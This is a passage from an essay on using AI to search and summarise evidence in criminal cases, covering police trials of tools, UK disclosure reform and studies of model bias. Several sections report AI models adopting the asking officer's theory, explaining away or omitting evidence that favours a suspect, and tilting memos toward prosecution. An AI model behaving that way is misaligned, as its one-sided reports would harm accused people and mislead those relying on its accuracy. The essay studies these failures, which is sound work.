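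### Are human reviewers any better?

Studies of civil litigation, where companies often have to search millions of documents for material to give their opponents, suggest that lawyers who read every document still miss more than many people assume.

In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot gave two new teams a sample of 5,000 documents that lawyers had already reviewed during a merger inquiry. Each team picked out only about half of the documents that the original lawyers had considered relevant. The study shows how much judgments of relevance depend on the reviewer, though it can't show which reviewers were right.

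Grossman and Cormack compared software-assisted review with manual review more directly in their 2011 paper, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery*. They used results from a government-run contest to search emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Over five searches, people who used software to choose what to read found about 77 percent of the relevant documents, while people who read everything found about 59 percent. Of the documents the software users selected, 85 percent were relevant, compared with 32 percent for the people who read everything. The software users read only about 2 percent of the collection. However, the two teams that used software were among the best in the contest, and Cormack had worked on one of them, so an average police force shouldn't expect the same results.

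Software in unskilled hands can do much worse, and its users may not notice. In a 1985 study, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron followed lawyers defending a company in a lawsuit over an accident. The lawyers ran keyword searches on about 40,000 documents until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of what they needed, but they had found only about 20 percent. This was partly because people on the company's side avoided the word "accident" and wrote about an "event" or an "unfortunate situation". People who text about an alleged assault are at least as likely to avoid the obvious word.

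All three studies concern relevance to a topic, which is easier to judge than whether a document helps an accused person. They also predate modern language models, which should be far better at interpreting phrases like "unfortunate situation". But a police force can't infer from the models' general ability what share of the helpful messages they would find on a teenager's phone, full of slang, photographs and half-finished conversations. Fisher's review gives no measured recall for any tool. In the government's response of July 2026, the Home Office leaves it to a new forum to agree on how to measure accuracy.

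In the assault case, a tool should be judged against what officers do now. No officer was going to spend 167 hours going through the phone. If she would otherwise read 300 messages that mention violence, a tool with 90 percent recall would be a huge improvement, and even one with 60 percent recall would find about seven of the 12.

### A message helps only if the reviewer knows the defence

The hardest problem is recognizing which messages matter, which depends more on knowing the rest of the case than on reading ability. The 12 messages help the suspect because he says the contact was friendly. If he said instead that he was in another city that night, they would do little for him, and the most valuable item on the phone might be a message in which the complainant asks a friend whether he is back from Leeds yet. If the prosecution relied on a bruise, a text about a fall at hockey practice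 would matter, but no reviewer, human or otherwise, could see why without knowing about the bruise.

Investigators often don't know what the defence will be when they search. A suspect may say nothing in his interview, as the law allows, or his lawyer may not yet know which facts are in dispute. In the Crown Court the defence later has to set out its case in a written statement, but Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, found that these statements are frequently late or inadequate. Officers can also ignore a defence they heard on the first day, as happened in the robbery case in which nobody checked police intelligence.

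Software has an advantage here because it can easily repeat a search. An officer who has spent a month reading a phone won't willingly start again when the defence statement arrives. A program can check the same 60,000 messages against the defence's account with little extra effort. Prosecutors already have a duty to keep disclosure under review as a case develops, and a fresh search after each defence statement would help them fulfil it.

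When the suspect has said nothing, the police could search for several possible defences at once. They might look for signs that he was elsewhere, that the contact was friendly, that the complainant had confused him with someone else, that she had a reason to invent the story or that her injury had another cause. Each search would add false alarms. If five searches each wrongly flagged a different 2 percent of the messages, the officer would have about 6,000 to read, which would take nearly 17 hours. That is a lot of work for one phone, but it is only a tenth of the time needed to read everything.

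Even this would miss some evidence. A taxi receipt from 11:40 p.m. may mean nothing until someone compares it with the time on a security camera. A system with access to the whole case might make that connection, but one that searches only a single phone can't.

### 81 years of work in 30 hours

British police have publicised how fast these tools are, but not how much they find. Avon and Somerset Police tried an Australian system called Söze on 27 complex cases. It searches videos, financial records, phone data and documents. Martin (2024), in *AI could be used to solve Britain's most notorious cold cases*, reported that Söze reviewed all the evidence in 30 hours, which might have taken a person up to 81 years. Scottish Legal News' *England* instead described the 81 years of manual work as "data structuring analysis", and said the software finished it in about six hours.

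Either figure would be impressive, but the 81 years are an estimate, and they equal exactly three years per case, which suggests a rough assumption more than a measurement. Structuring data, such as sorting calls and messages into a timeline, is also a different job from deciding which of them help the suspect. To test how well Söze does the second job, the force would have needed to know what exculpatory evidence the 27 files contained and count how much of it Söze found.

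The force then ran an 18-month trial. On 12 February 2026 the area's elected police and crime commissioner (PCC) approved a three-year contract. The decision, Avon and Somerset PCC's *SOZE* (2026), credits the system with "improved evidence discovery" and less reliance on specialist staff, but gives no figures for either. It justifies the purchase by citing the risk that digital evidence will overwhelm the police and let offenders escape justice, and doesn't mention suspects whom the evidence might clear.

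The commissioner asked for a report every six months on how much officers use the system. The force also plans to track time saved, evidence discovered and "stronger case outcomes", but the decision leaves unclear whether clearing an innocent suspect would count as one. Counting the cases in which Söze found evidence in the suspect's favour would take the force little extra work, since officers should be recording that evidence anyway.

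### The Fisher review and the new police code

Jonathan Fisher, a barrister, published his review of disclosure in March 2025 after consulting more than 200 people. He made 45 recommendations and concluded that the law was broadly sound but that investigators could no longer apply it by hand. The SFO's largest case contains 48 million documents. Even at ten seconds each, one officer working normal hours would need about 77 years to read them.

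Fisher's central proposal on technology was to amend the police code of practice. The amended code would confirm that officers may use software to find relevant material and material that could meet the disclosure test, and that nobody has to review every item by hand. Prosecutors could also use the software when officers identify a large volume of material that may help the defence. Fisher thought existing methods might be good enough in cases with little material.

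English courts had already moved in this direction. In *R v Pearson* (2006) the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that the Crown had to "trawl through every word or byte" of an enormous collection, and approved the use of keywords. In *R v Richards* (2015) it added that the law does not require prosecutors to do the impossible. Because both rulings concerned very large volumes of evidence, the amended code could matter more in everyday cases, where an officer with one phone may still be unsure whether he can leave most of it unread.

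The government published its response on 14 July 2026 and accepted most of the recommendations, at least in part. It will amend the code as Fisher proposed and write a protocol on AI in disclosure that sets expectations for testing and record-keeping. It also agreed to explore a pilot of his "intensive disclosure regime" for the most complex cases. Under this regime, a judge would hold a separate hearing on disclosure, and the defence would have to say whether it accepted the prosecution's search methods and what else it wanted searched.

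The government wants AI to describe evidence as well as find it. According to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, a new national centre called PoliceAI will pilot tools that summarise digital material, aiming to use them in every force in 2027. Officials say such tools must prove accurate in real working conditions before wider use. The government that made the announcement has since left office, so the timetable may change. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) reported in October 2026 that forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements.

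Summaries can also hide important evidence, even when they are accurate. A schedule could correctly describe the most important conversation in the case as "messages between complainant and suspect about weekend plans", and a prosecutor who read that might never open the messages. Fisher supports automatic descriptions, which the tax authority has already tried. But he notes that a person who knows the case may pick out a telling detail that a model would omit, and he warns against "inadvertently hiding important information from the defence".

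### Whose judgment does the software aid?

Defence lawyers object to these plans for several reasons. The solicitors' firm Lewis Nedas' *AI in disclosure* lists missed evidence, officers who trust the software too readily and confusion about who is responsible for a mistake. The firm is advertising to people accused of crimes, but these worries are reasonable. Eddison-Cook, who works for another defence firm, argues in more detail that a lawyer challenging a search may now have to understand what data a classifier was trained on or how an officer worded the instructions to a language model. Large companies can pay for that expertise, but clients on legal aid usually can't. He also wants independent specialists to keep testing the tools, because a government auditor could miss a biased result as easily as a solicitor could.

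The government replies that technology is "an aid" to careful disclosure and does not replace legal duties or professional judgment. PoliceAI's interim director says much the same, and Avon and Somerset Police's *Our use of Artificial Intelligence* promises that AI will support officers' judgment without replacing it. This fairly describes the 1,200 or so messages that the software flags, since an officer reads them and decides. But nobody judges the other 58,800 individually, and the amended code will not require anyone to. For those, the officer uses her judgment only in the search itself, when she chooses which account of the evening to describe and how far down the list to read.

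That is still a real responsibility, and I think the government would have a stronger case if it said so. The old system didn't apply human judgment to every message either, as Allan's case showed. Fisher even hopes that software will reduce the effect of an officer's natural bias. It could, if the officer has to search for the suspect's account as well as the complainant's. If she can choose the search herself, the software will mostly help her find what she expected.

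The defence could help search for exculpatory material. Fisher wants defence lawyers to have the fullest possible access to the technology, but giving them the whole phone would expose the complainant's private life. To avoid this, Leveson suggested that the defence propose search terms for unused material, a judge settle any dispute, and the prosecution run the search and hand over the results. The government accepted the principle but has not yet decided on deadlines, how much discretion judges should have or how the idea would work with AI tools. Police and prosecutors also broadly supported it, though they warned about cost and delay. Their concern is understandable, because even a search that takes minutes may produce 1,200 private messages, which somebody has to read before the defence sees them.

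## Do AI systems weigh the case for and against a suspect evenly?

Even if a search tool shows an officer all 12 messages, the program that summarises the case can still treat them as unimportant. In the largest experiment on this question, published in January 2026, an AI model favoured prosecution in almost every kind of case, but the researchers used a model that was already out of date. Tests of newer models suggest a different danger, which is that many of them tend to adopt the theory of the person asking. For an AI investigator, that person is usually a police officer who has a suspect.

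### 140,000 memos about 20 arrests

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, for racial bias. They randomly selected 20 real police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, all about arrests for minor theft or drug offences. They made 30 copies of each report, half with a typically Black name for the suspect and half with a typically white one, and stated his race as well. For each copy, they had the model write a legal memo and score the case on a 100-point scale, where a score above 50 meant that the prosecutor should file charges.

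The researchers also wrote a second version of every report, adding a legal flaw. Eight reports got a minor flaw, such as a small inconsistency. Four got a moderate one, which might make some of the evidence unreliable or inadmissible. The other eight got a severe one that undermined the whole case, for example because the police had the wrong person. The model acted as an assistant to either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, with either a short or a detailed prompt. It answered each request 30 times, which produced more than 140,000 memos.

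The suspect's race changed the score by only about half a point. A report without a planted flaw scored about 74 with the detailed defence prompt and 6.6 points higher with the detailed prosecutor prompt. The table shows how many points each kind of flaw took off the score, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Planted flaw | Detailed, defence | Detailed, prosecutor | Short, defence | Short, prosecutor |
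|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 4.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Moderate | 5.8 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Severe | 35.2 | 31.7 | 15.0 | 27.7 |

Some memos mentioned a flaw in the case and then disregarded it. In one, written for a defence lawyer, the model predicted charges while noting that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine. In another case, the police had stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public pavement, then searched him and found a gram or two of crack. A court would probably exclude the drugs, but the model cited the seriousness of the offence and recommended prosecution. The average score fell to about 45 when a memo mentioned a legal problem, but the model still favoured prosecution in 36 percent of those cases.

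### Which of these results hold up?

The defence prompts are weak evidence of bias because they required a prediction of how the prosecutor was likely to proceed, not a judgement about what ought to happen. A defence lawyer who thinks a case is weak may still expect charges, so a high score could be a sensible prediction.

The comparison between short and detailed prompts is also unreliable. Scores were about 11 points higher with the short defence prompt than with the detailed one. But the short prompts asked for a score out of 10 and defined no midpoint. The detailed prosecutor prompt used a scale from 0 to 100, defined 50 as an evenly balanced case, and told the model to consider diversion programmes and limited resources. Any of these differences could have affected the scores.

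Nobody gave the same files to human prosecutors. One report concerned the theft of goods worth $13, and its average score was 70.9. That score would look harsh in an office that diverts such cases and normal in one that charges them. Every report ended in an arrest, so the police had already screened out some weak cases.

These objections don't undermine the finding that the model responded weakly to all but the most severe flaws, because that finding comes from comparing two versions of the same report. The researchers designed the minor flaws to be too small to defeat a case, so a drop of four points may be about right. The drop of six points or less for moderate flaws is much harder to justify, since those flaws were meant to be serious enough to raise reasonable doubt about parts of the case. But that result is based on only four reports.

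It also comes from a model that OpenAI released in 2023. Pulvino and colleagues reply that newer models will have their own leanings, which will stay hidden until someone tests for them. That is a good argument for testing, but we can't infer from it which way a newer model would lean.

### Newer models and the prosecution's story

A newer model can learn to recognise at least one kind of flaw. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi trained language models to identify illegal police stops from the police's written accounts, using 41,332 stops that lawyers had already assessed. Their best model, a version of GPT-4.1, was over 90 percent accurate, and 95 percent accurate on the 85 percent of cases where it was most confident. However, it had many worked examples and only one question to answer, while a general assistant drafting a charging memo has to notice an illegal stop without being asked.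 Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many of the illegal stops the model missed.

Results are worse when a model has to decide whether someone is guilty. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) tested models on 3,412 real criminal judgments from South Korea, many of them acquittals. They argue that the facts in such judgments usually follow the prosecution's version of events. When prompted to work through the legal elements of an offence, GPT-4.1-mini found 60 percent of the acquitted defendants guilty, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 77 percent. Both are small, cheap models from 2025, and larger ones may do better.

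Some of these errors may come from the text rather than the model. If the description left out what a defence witness said, no reader could have taken it into account. Suspects face the same risk when an AI investigator works from a police report, which may also leave out evidence in their favour.

Jeong and Lee then had a second copy of each model act as a defence lawyer and challenge the first at every step. The share of acquitted defendants that Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, found guilty fell from 84 to 17 percent, but the share of guilty defendants it cleared rose from 10 to 31 percent. Wrongful guilty findings fell much less with Gemini (77 to 62 percent) and barely changed with GPT-4.1-mini (60 to 58 percent). The method made things worse with Llama-3.1-8B. Jeong and Lee describe the added lawyer as a counterweight that moves the threshold for conviction more than it improves the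 reasoning. Because the effect varied between models, a police force that added a "defence agent" to its software would have to test it on the exact model it used.

### Starting from the officer's theory

In many cases the police report is the only official record of what happened. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, notes that it influences decisions from pretrial detention to plea bargaining. An AI investigator would often read the report first, so it matters whether a model can revise its initial view of a case.

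Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether ten recent models weigh evidence evenly. They gave the models 1,000 small collections of invented documents, with a search tool, a question with a known answer and a limited number of steps. In one experiment, the user said he believed a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. Accuracy fell by 42 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by 44 for the smaller Luna, by 34 for Qwen3-Next and by 15 to 22 for three others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect, and the tenth model had too many missing answers to judge.

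The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models' searches found less of the opposing evidence, partly because the tool matched keywords and the models searched for the name the user had suggested. Qwen3-Next usually had the opposing documents in its results but opened fewer of them. The other three mostly opened them and still gave the wrong answer more often. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) likewise separates bias in selecting evidence from bias in interpreting it. In the assault case, a model with selection bias would never open the 12 messages, while one with interpretation bias would open them and explain them away, as some of O'Brien's human volunteers did with ambiguous evidence.

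The order of the search results also affected the models' answers. Xiao and Yu swapped two documents on the first page so that either the one supporting the right answer or the one supporting the wrong answer came first. When the wrong one came first, nine of the ten models chose the wrong answer 8 to 66 percentage points more often. When the models received all the evidence at once and in full, only one showed a clear effect. This is a reason to give a model the whole file rather than a ranked list when the file is short enough to read in one go.

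Telling a model to look for evidence against its leading theory had mixed results. Accuracy rose by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and by 30 for GLM-5. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the opposing documents but became 10.5 points less accurate. These results come from tests on invented documents of about 18 words each, which are much easier to read than the contents of a real phone or a real witness statement.

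In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency with legal material. They rewrote 461 Chinese and American court cases as interviews in which a simulated client tells a lawyer a partial and sometimes mistaken story. Each of 26 AI models played the lawyer, asking questions and then writing a memo. The best, GPT-5.5, covered 84 percent of the relevant facts in its memos but handled only 58 percent correctly in light of what the court had found. It also scored only 58 percent for asking the follow-up questions that legal experts considered necessary. In a dispute about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 included 95 percent of the facts but handled just 10 percent correctly, because it accepted the client's theory that he was owed wages without first checking whether he was entitled to the bonus.

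Some of that gap is ordinary error, and a lawyer is supposed to take the client's side. Although an AI investigator isn't supposed to take the officer's side, an officer who asks it for a timeline of "the assault" is already telling it that an assault took place.

### What summaries leave out

Swiss prosecutors must consider evidence on both sides. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) wrote that duty into a prompt. They had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them criminal, in the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, or with no assigned role. They used two other AI models to check what each summary included and whether it favoured the defence.

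The prosecutor summaries included facts that helped the defence at nearly the same rate as facts that hurt it, with a difference of at most two percentage points. For the court's reasoning, they included points in the defence's favour 9 to 11 percentage points less often than points against it. That gap was about 3 percentage points in the defence lawyer's summaries and 4 to 6 percentage points when the model had no role.

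The role therefore made some difference even with the duty written into the prompt. But the researchers didn't test a prosecutor prompt without the duty, so they can't say whether the duty helped. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the cases. They judged that all of o1's defence summaries favoured the defence, but fewer than 20 percent of its prosecutor summaries did. A summary that doesn't favour the defence may still be fair, especially since the prosecution won 57 percent of the criminal cases.

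Giving a model a role can also change how it reads a suspect's words. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different political views, making 432,000 decisions in all. A defendant's emotional statements could count against him, and the juror's assigned ideology strongly affected how severe the verdict was. Since the models were imitating people, these results may show what they have learned about jurors rather than how they would assess a suspect's interview for the police.

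*TriBench-Ko* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that having a second model check the first one's summary for gaps would be a reliable safeguard. It tested whether 13 models could judge prepared statements about Korean legal material as true or false, and some of the false ones left out something important. Failing to notice such omissions was one of the models' main weaknesses. However, only 25 of the 1,414 test items concerned omissions in the analysis of evidence, and the test doesn't measure how often models leave things out of summaries they write themselves.

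Hardly anyone has measured whether AI systems used in police work weigh the case for and against a suspect evenly. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) listed 15 tasks that language models could do for the police in England and Wales, and 17 risks. One task is to find passages in which witness statements corroborate each other. If nobody also asks for the contradictions, the result could make a weak case look strong. They found little research on how such tools perform. The main exception was an evaluation of a Hertfordshire police tool that drafts witness statements. It relied on interviews with users and others involved, and compared the tool's statements with ones that people had written. But the two sets came from different material, so the comparison can't show what either left out. The published studies give no figure for how often a current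 model leaves messages that favour the suspect out of its summary of a real investigation.

### When a person is the safeguard

Police and vendors usually answer such worries by promising that a person will check the output. The Record quotes a user of TimePilot, an AI tool that summarises evidence for police and prosecutors, who says he always checks the source evidence before relying on the tool's output. This would expose a message the tool had invented, but not one it had left out.

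Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, and it affects experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with what they believed was an AI system. The system gave the right category for the first ten scans, then the wrong one for 12 of the next 40. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the system was right, but only 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were right 20 percent of the time when it was wrong.

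Those radiologists had the whole scan in front of them, so they were in a better position to notice a mistake than a prosecutor who reads a summary instead of the whole file. A 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, which Pulvino and colleagues cite, comes closer to the prosecutor's situation. In a simulated flight task, people with a computer aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they did worse at monitoring than people without one.

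Professionals don't always defer. Pulvino and colleagues also cite research by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) on judges who received computer-generated risk scores. The judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but they seemed to rely on the scores less over time. Judges see each defendant in court and may come to distrust a score that doesn't fit, whereas a prosecutor gets no such warning about a message she has never seen.

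The lawyers in Liam Allan's case took an officer's word about the phone. They might have trusted a program even more if it had been right in their last hundred cases. No prosecutors took part in Pulvino and colleagues' experiment, so it didn't test how prosecutors would respond to a one-sided memo. The researchers expect overworked offices to adopt these tools to save time, not to spend more time checking the output.

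## Could an AI investigator be bound to a duty of objectivity?

If an overworked prosecutor won't reliably notice what an AI system has left out, the duty of objectivity has to apply before the output reaches her. The law could impose it on the agency that uses the system, on the people who design and buy it, or on the system's conduct. Suppose an officer loads the complainant's phone and types "find threats and mentions of injury". A duty on the agency would put the police force in breach, because it asked about only one side. A duty on design and purchase would require a product that also searches for evidence supporting the suspect's version of events, whatever the officer types. A duty on the system's conduct would require the software to detect that the instruction is one-sided, and either search for the other side or alert someone.

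### The agency and the product

The law already binds an agency that uses an AI investigator to a duty of objectivity. Police in England and Wales must pursue reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect, whatever tools they use, and a German prosecutor can't pass the duty in section 160(2) on to a supplier. Wallace (2026), in *Hardwiring Justice*, tells American prosecutors that they remain accountable when AI-assisted work is wrong.

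Accountability gives an office a reason to be careful, but it doesn't enable the office to check a search whose workings it can't see. In *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution*, a set of guidelines for prosecution offices in the Americas, Pizarro Zúñiga (2026) doubts that human review protects anyone's rights in offices with heavy caseloads. Reviewers often lack the time, and even those who have it may lack the technical means to question the output.

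He therefore treats the choice of supplier as a key decision. An office that buys a system it can't audit limits its ability to correct or justify decisions based on it. His guidelines also apply the duty of objectivity directly to software. He says offices should configure and use investigative AI tools so that evidence of guilt and evidence of innocence get equal weight.

"Equal weight" makes sense as a rule about effort, because an honest report on a phone that holds 400 threats and one ambiguous friendly text will be lopsided. A purchase contract could require the supplier to measure recall separately for exculpatory evidence, let outside experts test the product, and keep a search for the suspect's account switched on by default. Avon and Somerset didn't mention clearing suspects in its published reasons for buying Söze, which shows how easily a buyer can overlook that half of the job.

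### Software that refuses unlawful orders

An AI system that chooses its next step might have conduct of its own to regulate, unlike a keyword index. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders and illegal methods, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They call an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its user an "AI henchman". Under their proposal, the law would treat AI agents as "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily any rights. They write that although we blame the stabber and not the knife, it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it were able to, and if it could tell that someone was about to use it for murder.

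The idea builds on ordinary agency law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this law developed on the assumption that human agents remain obliged to obey the law, whatever their employer tells them. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI is strongest where software replaces officials, because legal immunities make it hard to sue the state afterwards.

An AI investigator of this kind could have refused to change the date on the floppy disk in Osaka. It could also refuse to leave the 12 messages off a list of unused material. But the proposal is mainly about refusal, and a duty of objectivity requires an investigator to act. Nobody gave an unlawful order in Liam Allan's case, so a system that refused every illegal instruction and otherwise did as the officer asked could have searched only for threats. To comply with the duty, it would have to treat its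 own failure to look further as a breach and go beyond its instructions, which means giving it more discretion.

An AI investigator would also have to work out what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider, as one option, having the agent predict how a court would rule, but point out that many rules binding the executive rarely reach a court. The duty of objectivity is nearly such a rule. A system that learned from the *Yekatom* judges' reluctance to review investigations might conclude that a cursory search was safe.

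More than 40 scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they asked whether such a system should follow the text of a law or its purpose, and whether people would accept software that enforced every rule perfectly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for humans may fail when software acts at superhuman speed or scale.

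That warning applies to searches. A detective told to pursue "all reasonable lines of inquiry" soon runs out of time, which incidentally protects the privacy of the complainant's friends. Software could read everything on their phones too, if the police obtained them, and a literal reading of the duty might seem to require it. The law would have to set limits on these searches, because it could no longer rely partly on detectives getting tired.

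Some participants in Cambridge preferred to give AI systems duties of loyalty to several groups, perhaps including the general public. This resembles a prosecutor's position, but it would not settle how much of the complainant's privacy the software should give up for the suspect's sake. A legislature or a judge is better placed to decide that.

### Turning the duty into steps

Words like "reasonable" and "equally" are hard to turn into instructions that an outsider can check. Breaking the duty into steps helps, though every step still requires some human judgment.

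Before searching the phone, the system would list the rival explanations. In the assault case, these would include the complainant's account and the suspect's account that the contact was friendly. The list might also include the possibilities that what happened was less serious than the charge, or that an injury had another cause. A rule can require the list to contain the suspect's account in his own words and can let his lawyer add to it. But no rule can specify in advance which other explanations are worth pursuing, and software could generate them indefinitely.

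The system would then state what evidence each explanation would probably have left behind, and search for it. If the contact was friendly, there may be ordinary messages from the days afterwards. If the complainant was afraid, she may have told a friend or changed her plans. A rule can require the system to cover the same dates and people, and spend the same time reading, for each explanation. An officer still has to decide whether it is proportionate to open the complainant's conversations with her friends.

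Some evidence can be lost before the search is finished. If the bar where the two met overwrites its camera footage after a week, the system could flag the deadline on the day of the complaint and draft a request to keep the recording. Asking the bar to keep the footage intrudes on people less than viewing the footage does, so the law could set a low threshold for preserving evidence and a higher one for examining it. A person with legal authority would still have to approve any seizure and, if the evidence was a witness's phone, weigh the intrusion.

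The system would begin each report to the officer with any evidence against the leading explanation. A rule can require it to quote each message in full, with the surrounding conversation and a link to the original. Deciding which messages count as such evidence is harder, because applying even a simple test, such as whether a message would hurt the prosecution's case, may require knowing a detail elsewhere in the file.

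Finally, the system would record the lines of inquiry that nobody pursued, and why. Software can automatically log every search, the point where the officer stopped reading, and any source that nobody opened, such as the phone of a friend the suspect named. This is the easiest step to specify, and it would fill a gap in the traditional case file. However, the log can include only the lines that a person or the system had identified, and a supervisor or judge would have to decide whether the reasons were good enough. In Allan's case, a log showing how little the officer had read would have made it much easier to challenge his reasons for not searching further.

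### What software has in its favour

An AI investigator has no career at stake, so it lacks the motives that led Tsunehiko Maeda to hide evidence. But officials obey the law partly because they could go to prison or lose their reputations, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an AI agent merely loyal to its user would have neither fear. Such an investigator would have one less reason to disclose evidence.

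An AI investigator has a clearer advantage in how much it can read. If software can search a whole phone overnight, a police force can no longer plead lack of time, and this could change what the law regards as a reasonable search. A court might accept that an officer never opened most of the messages, but not that a software search left them out. Some of the work discussed at the Cambridge workshop suggests that comparing AI with a reasonable person sets the standard too low for tasks that AI does better.

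The same instructions would also apply in every case. A suspect in a small, busy police station could get the same search as a suspect in a famous murder inquiry. The German prosecution offices that Shawn Boyne visited did not offer that consistency. Defence lawyers could study one published set of instructions and challenge it once, instead of guessing what each officer had done.

Uniformity also means that one mistake can affect every case. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge's reading of the law could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, and suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges should settle such questions first. A faulty update to a national police system could be just as serious, making the search worse for every suspect in the country on the same day, though a correction would spread as quickly.

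### Who can rewrite the instructions?

A state that writes an AI investigator's instructions can also change them. German ministers have power over prosecutors too, but a minister who wanted an alibi ignored would need a prosecutor willing to obey. O'Keefe and colleagues regard a workforce of imperfectly loyal people as an important protection against tyranny. The Osaka case supports this view on a small scale, since one of Maeda's colleagues reported what he had done to the disk. Changing a line in a system's instructions takes fewer accomplices, and perhaps nobody else would notice.

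A legislature could make this harder by putting the core steps into law and requiring approval from outside the police for any change. Pizarro Zúñiga wants offices to keep a record of each significant use of AI, including the input data, model version, output, human review and final decision. If the record also contained the instructions in force that day, a court could later check whether someone had altered them.

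It would be unwise to rely instead on the software to refuse one-sided investigations. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a duty to follow the law would conflict with the American president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If the government decides what objectivity means, a system can follow the law as the government reads it and still search only for evidence of guilt. Control by an outside body therefore matters more here than the software's obedience.

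### One system arguing both sides

An AI investigator that has just built the case against a suspect may not be able to argue for him without being influenced by that case. Xiao and Yu found that some recent models readily adopt a theory the user suggests, and a system may do the same with its own first account of the case.

Software offers a remedy that a human prosecutor can't use. The police can start a new session that receives the original evidence and the suspect's account, but none of the first session's conclusions. They can also reverse the order in which the system reads the two accounts and compare the results. A second run costs little compared with an officer's time, and a disagreement between the runs would show her which parts of the evidence to read herself.

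A fresh session would not correct a bias that comes from the model's training, because both runs would share it. It also would not help much if both runs started from the same one-sided police report, so the people in charge would still need to give the system the underlying statements and recordings.

### Trusting a machine that claims to be neutral

Governments might also use an objective machine as an excuse to spend less on defence lawyers and experts, arguing that the police system has already looked for evidence of innocence. Jurors might give the software the kind of trust that helped to convict the accused in the *Boucher* case.

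No technical safeguard answers this objection, and a better system might make the problem worse because people would trust it more. The law could forbid prosecutors from citing the software's neutrality as evidence of guilt. It could also give the defence the search log and the money to study it. A good log would save defence lawyers time by showing them which lines of inquiry nobody pursued. But the software's findings would still need independent review, for the same reason that an objective prosecutor's do.

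### A duty without blame

Many people would say a program can't owe a duty, because it can't feel guilty and nobody can usefully punish it. Some participants in the Cambridge workshop feared that assigning duties to AI would draw attention away from its developers. Others thought an AI system with legal duties would also need rights, such as a right to a lawyer or an appeal, before anyone could fairly judge whether it had broken those duties. Lawfare largely accepts the concern about rights, but says AI agents could have far fewer rights than most legal persons.

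O'Keefe and colleagues reply that duties for AI agents would help define the duty of developers and users to make sure their agents follow the law. They suggest that courts could infer a system's intent from its instructions, the information it had received and its recorded reasoning. The law could also disregard intent and look only at the harmful act.

A duty of objectivity would work well without a requirement of intent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that ideas such as intent don't transfer easily to AI, but an observer can see that a program searched for threats and never for friendly messages without knowing what it intended. Intent matters mainly when the state wants to punish someone. A legislature could therefore write the duty as a standard for the system's behaviour and require the agency and the supplier to meet it, without deciding whether software is a legal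 actor. The safeguards critics want for an accused machine would then be unnecessary, because the machine would not be on trial.

### Other ways to use AI

Some critics of neutral prosecutors would prefer to give each side its own AI. The defence system would have only one task, and it might catch what the police system missed. Suppose each system finds 90 percent of the helpful messages and their misses are independent. Together they would find 99 percent, and the chance of finding all 12 would rise from 28 percent to 89 percent (0.99 to the power 12). If both systems were built on the same model, adding the second would help much less, because they would tend to miss the same messages.

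The defence system would also need access to the complainant's phone. It could run on a secure court server, with a judge settling disputes about what the defence may see, but somebody would have to pay for it. It would usually start late, and the bar may have overwritten its footage by the time the suspect has a lawyer. Separate systems would usefully supplement a duty on the police, but they can't replace the duty to secure evidence early.

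A more cautious option is to have people investigate and AI only check their work. Pizarro Zúñiga describes systems that compare a case file with an office's mandatory steps and report what is missing. In Allan's case, such a check could have revealed that the police's copy of a phone was missing from the schedule of unused material. In the Ohkawara case, it could have shown that nobody had tested the dryers.

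This approach works only if the mandatory steps include some that could clear a suspect. Pizarro Zúñiga recommends the checks partly because missed steps make convictions less likely, so an office could easily write a checklist that serves only the prosecution. He also cites research suggesting that algorithmic monitoring can increase stress and reduce professional discretion. Checking is still a sensible place to start, because a failed check leaves the human investigation no worse than before. But checking alone won't get the 60,000 messages read, and if the checking system searches them itself, it is an AI investigator and needs the same duty of objectivity.

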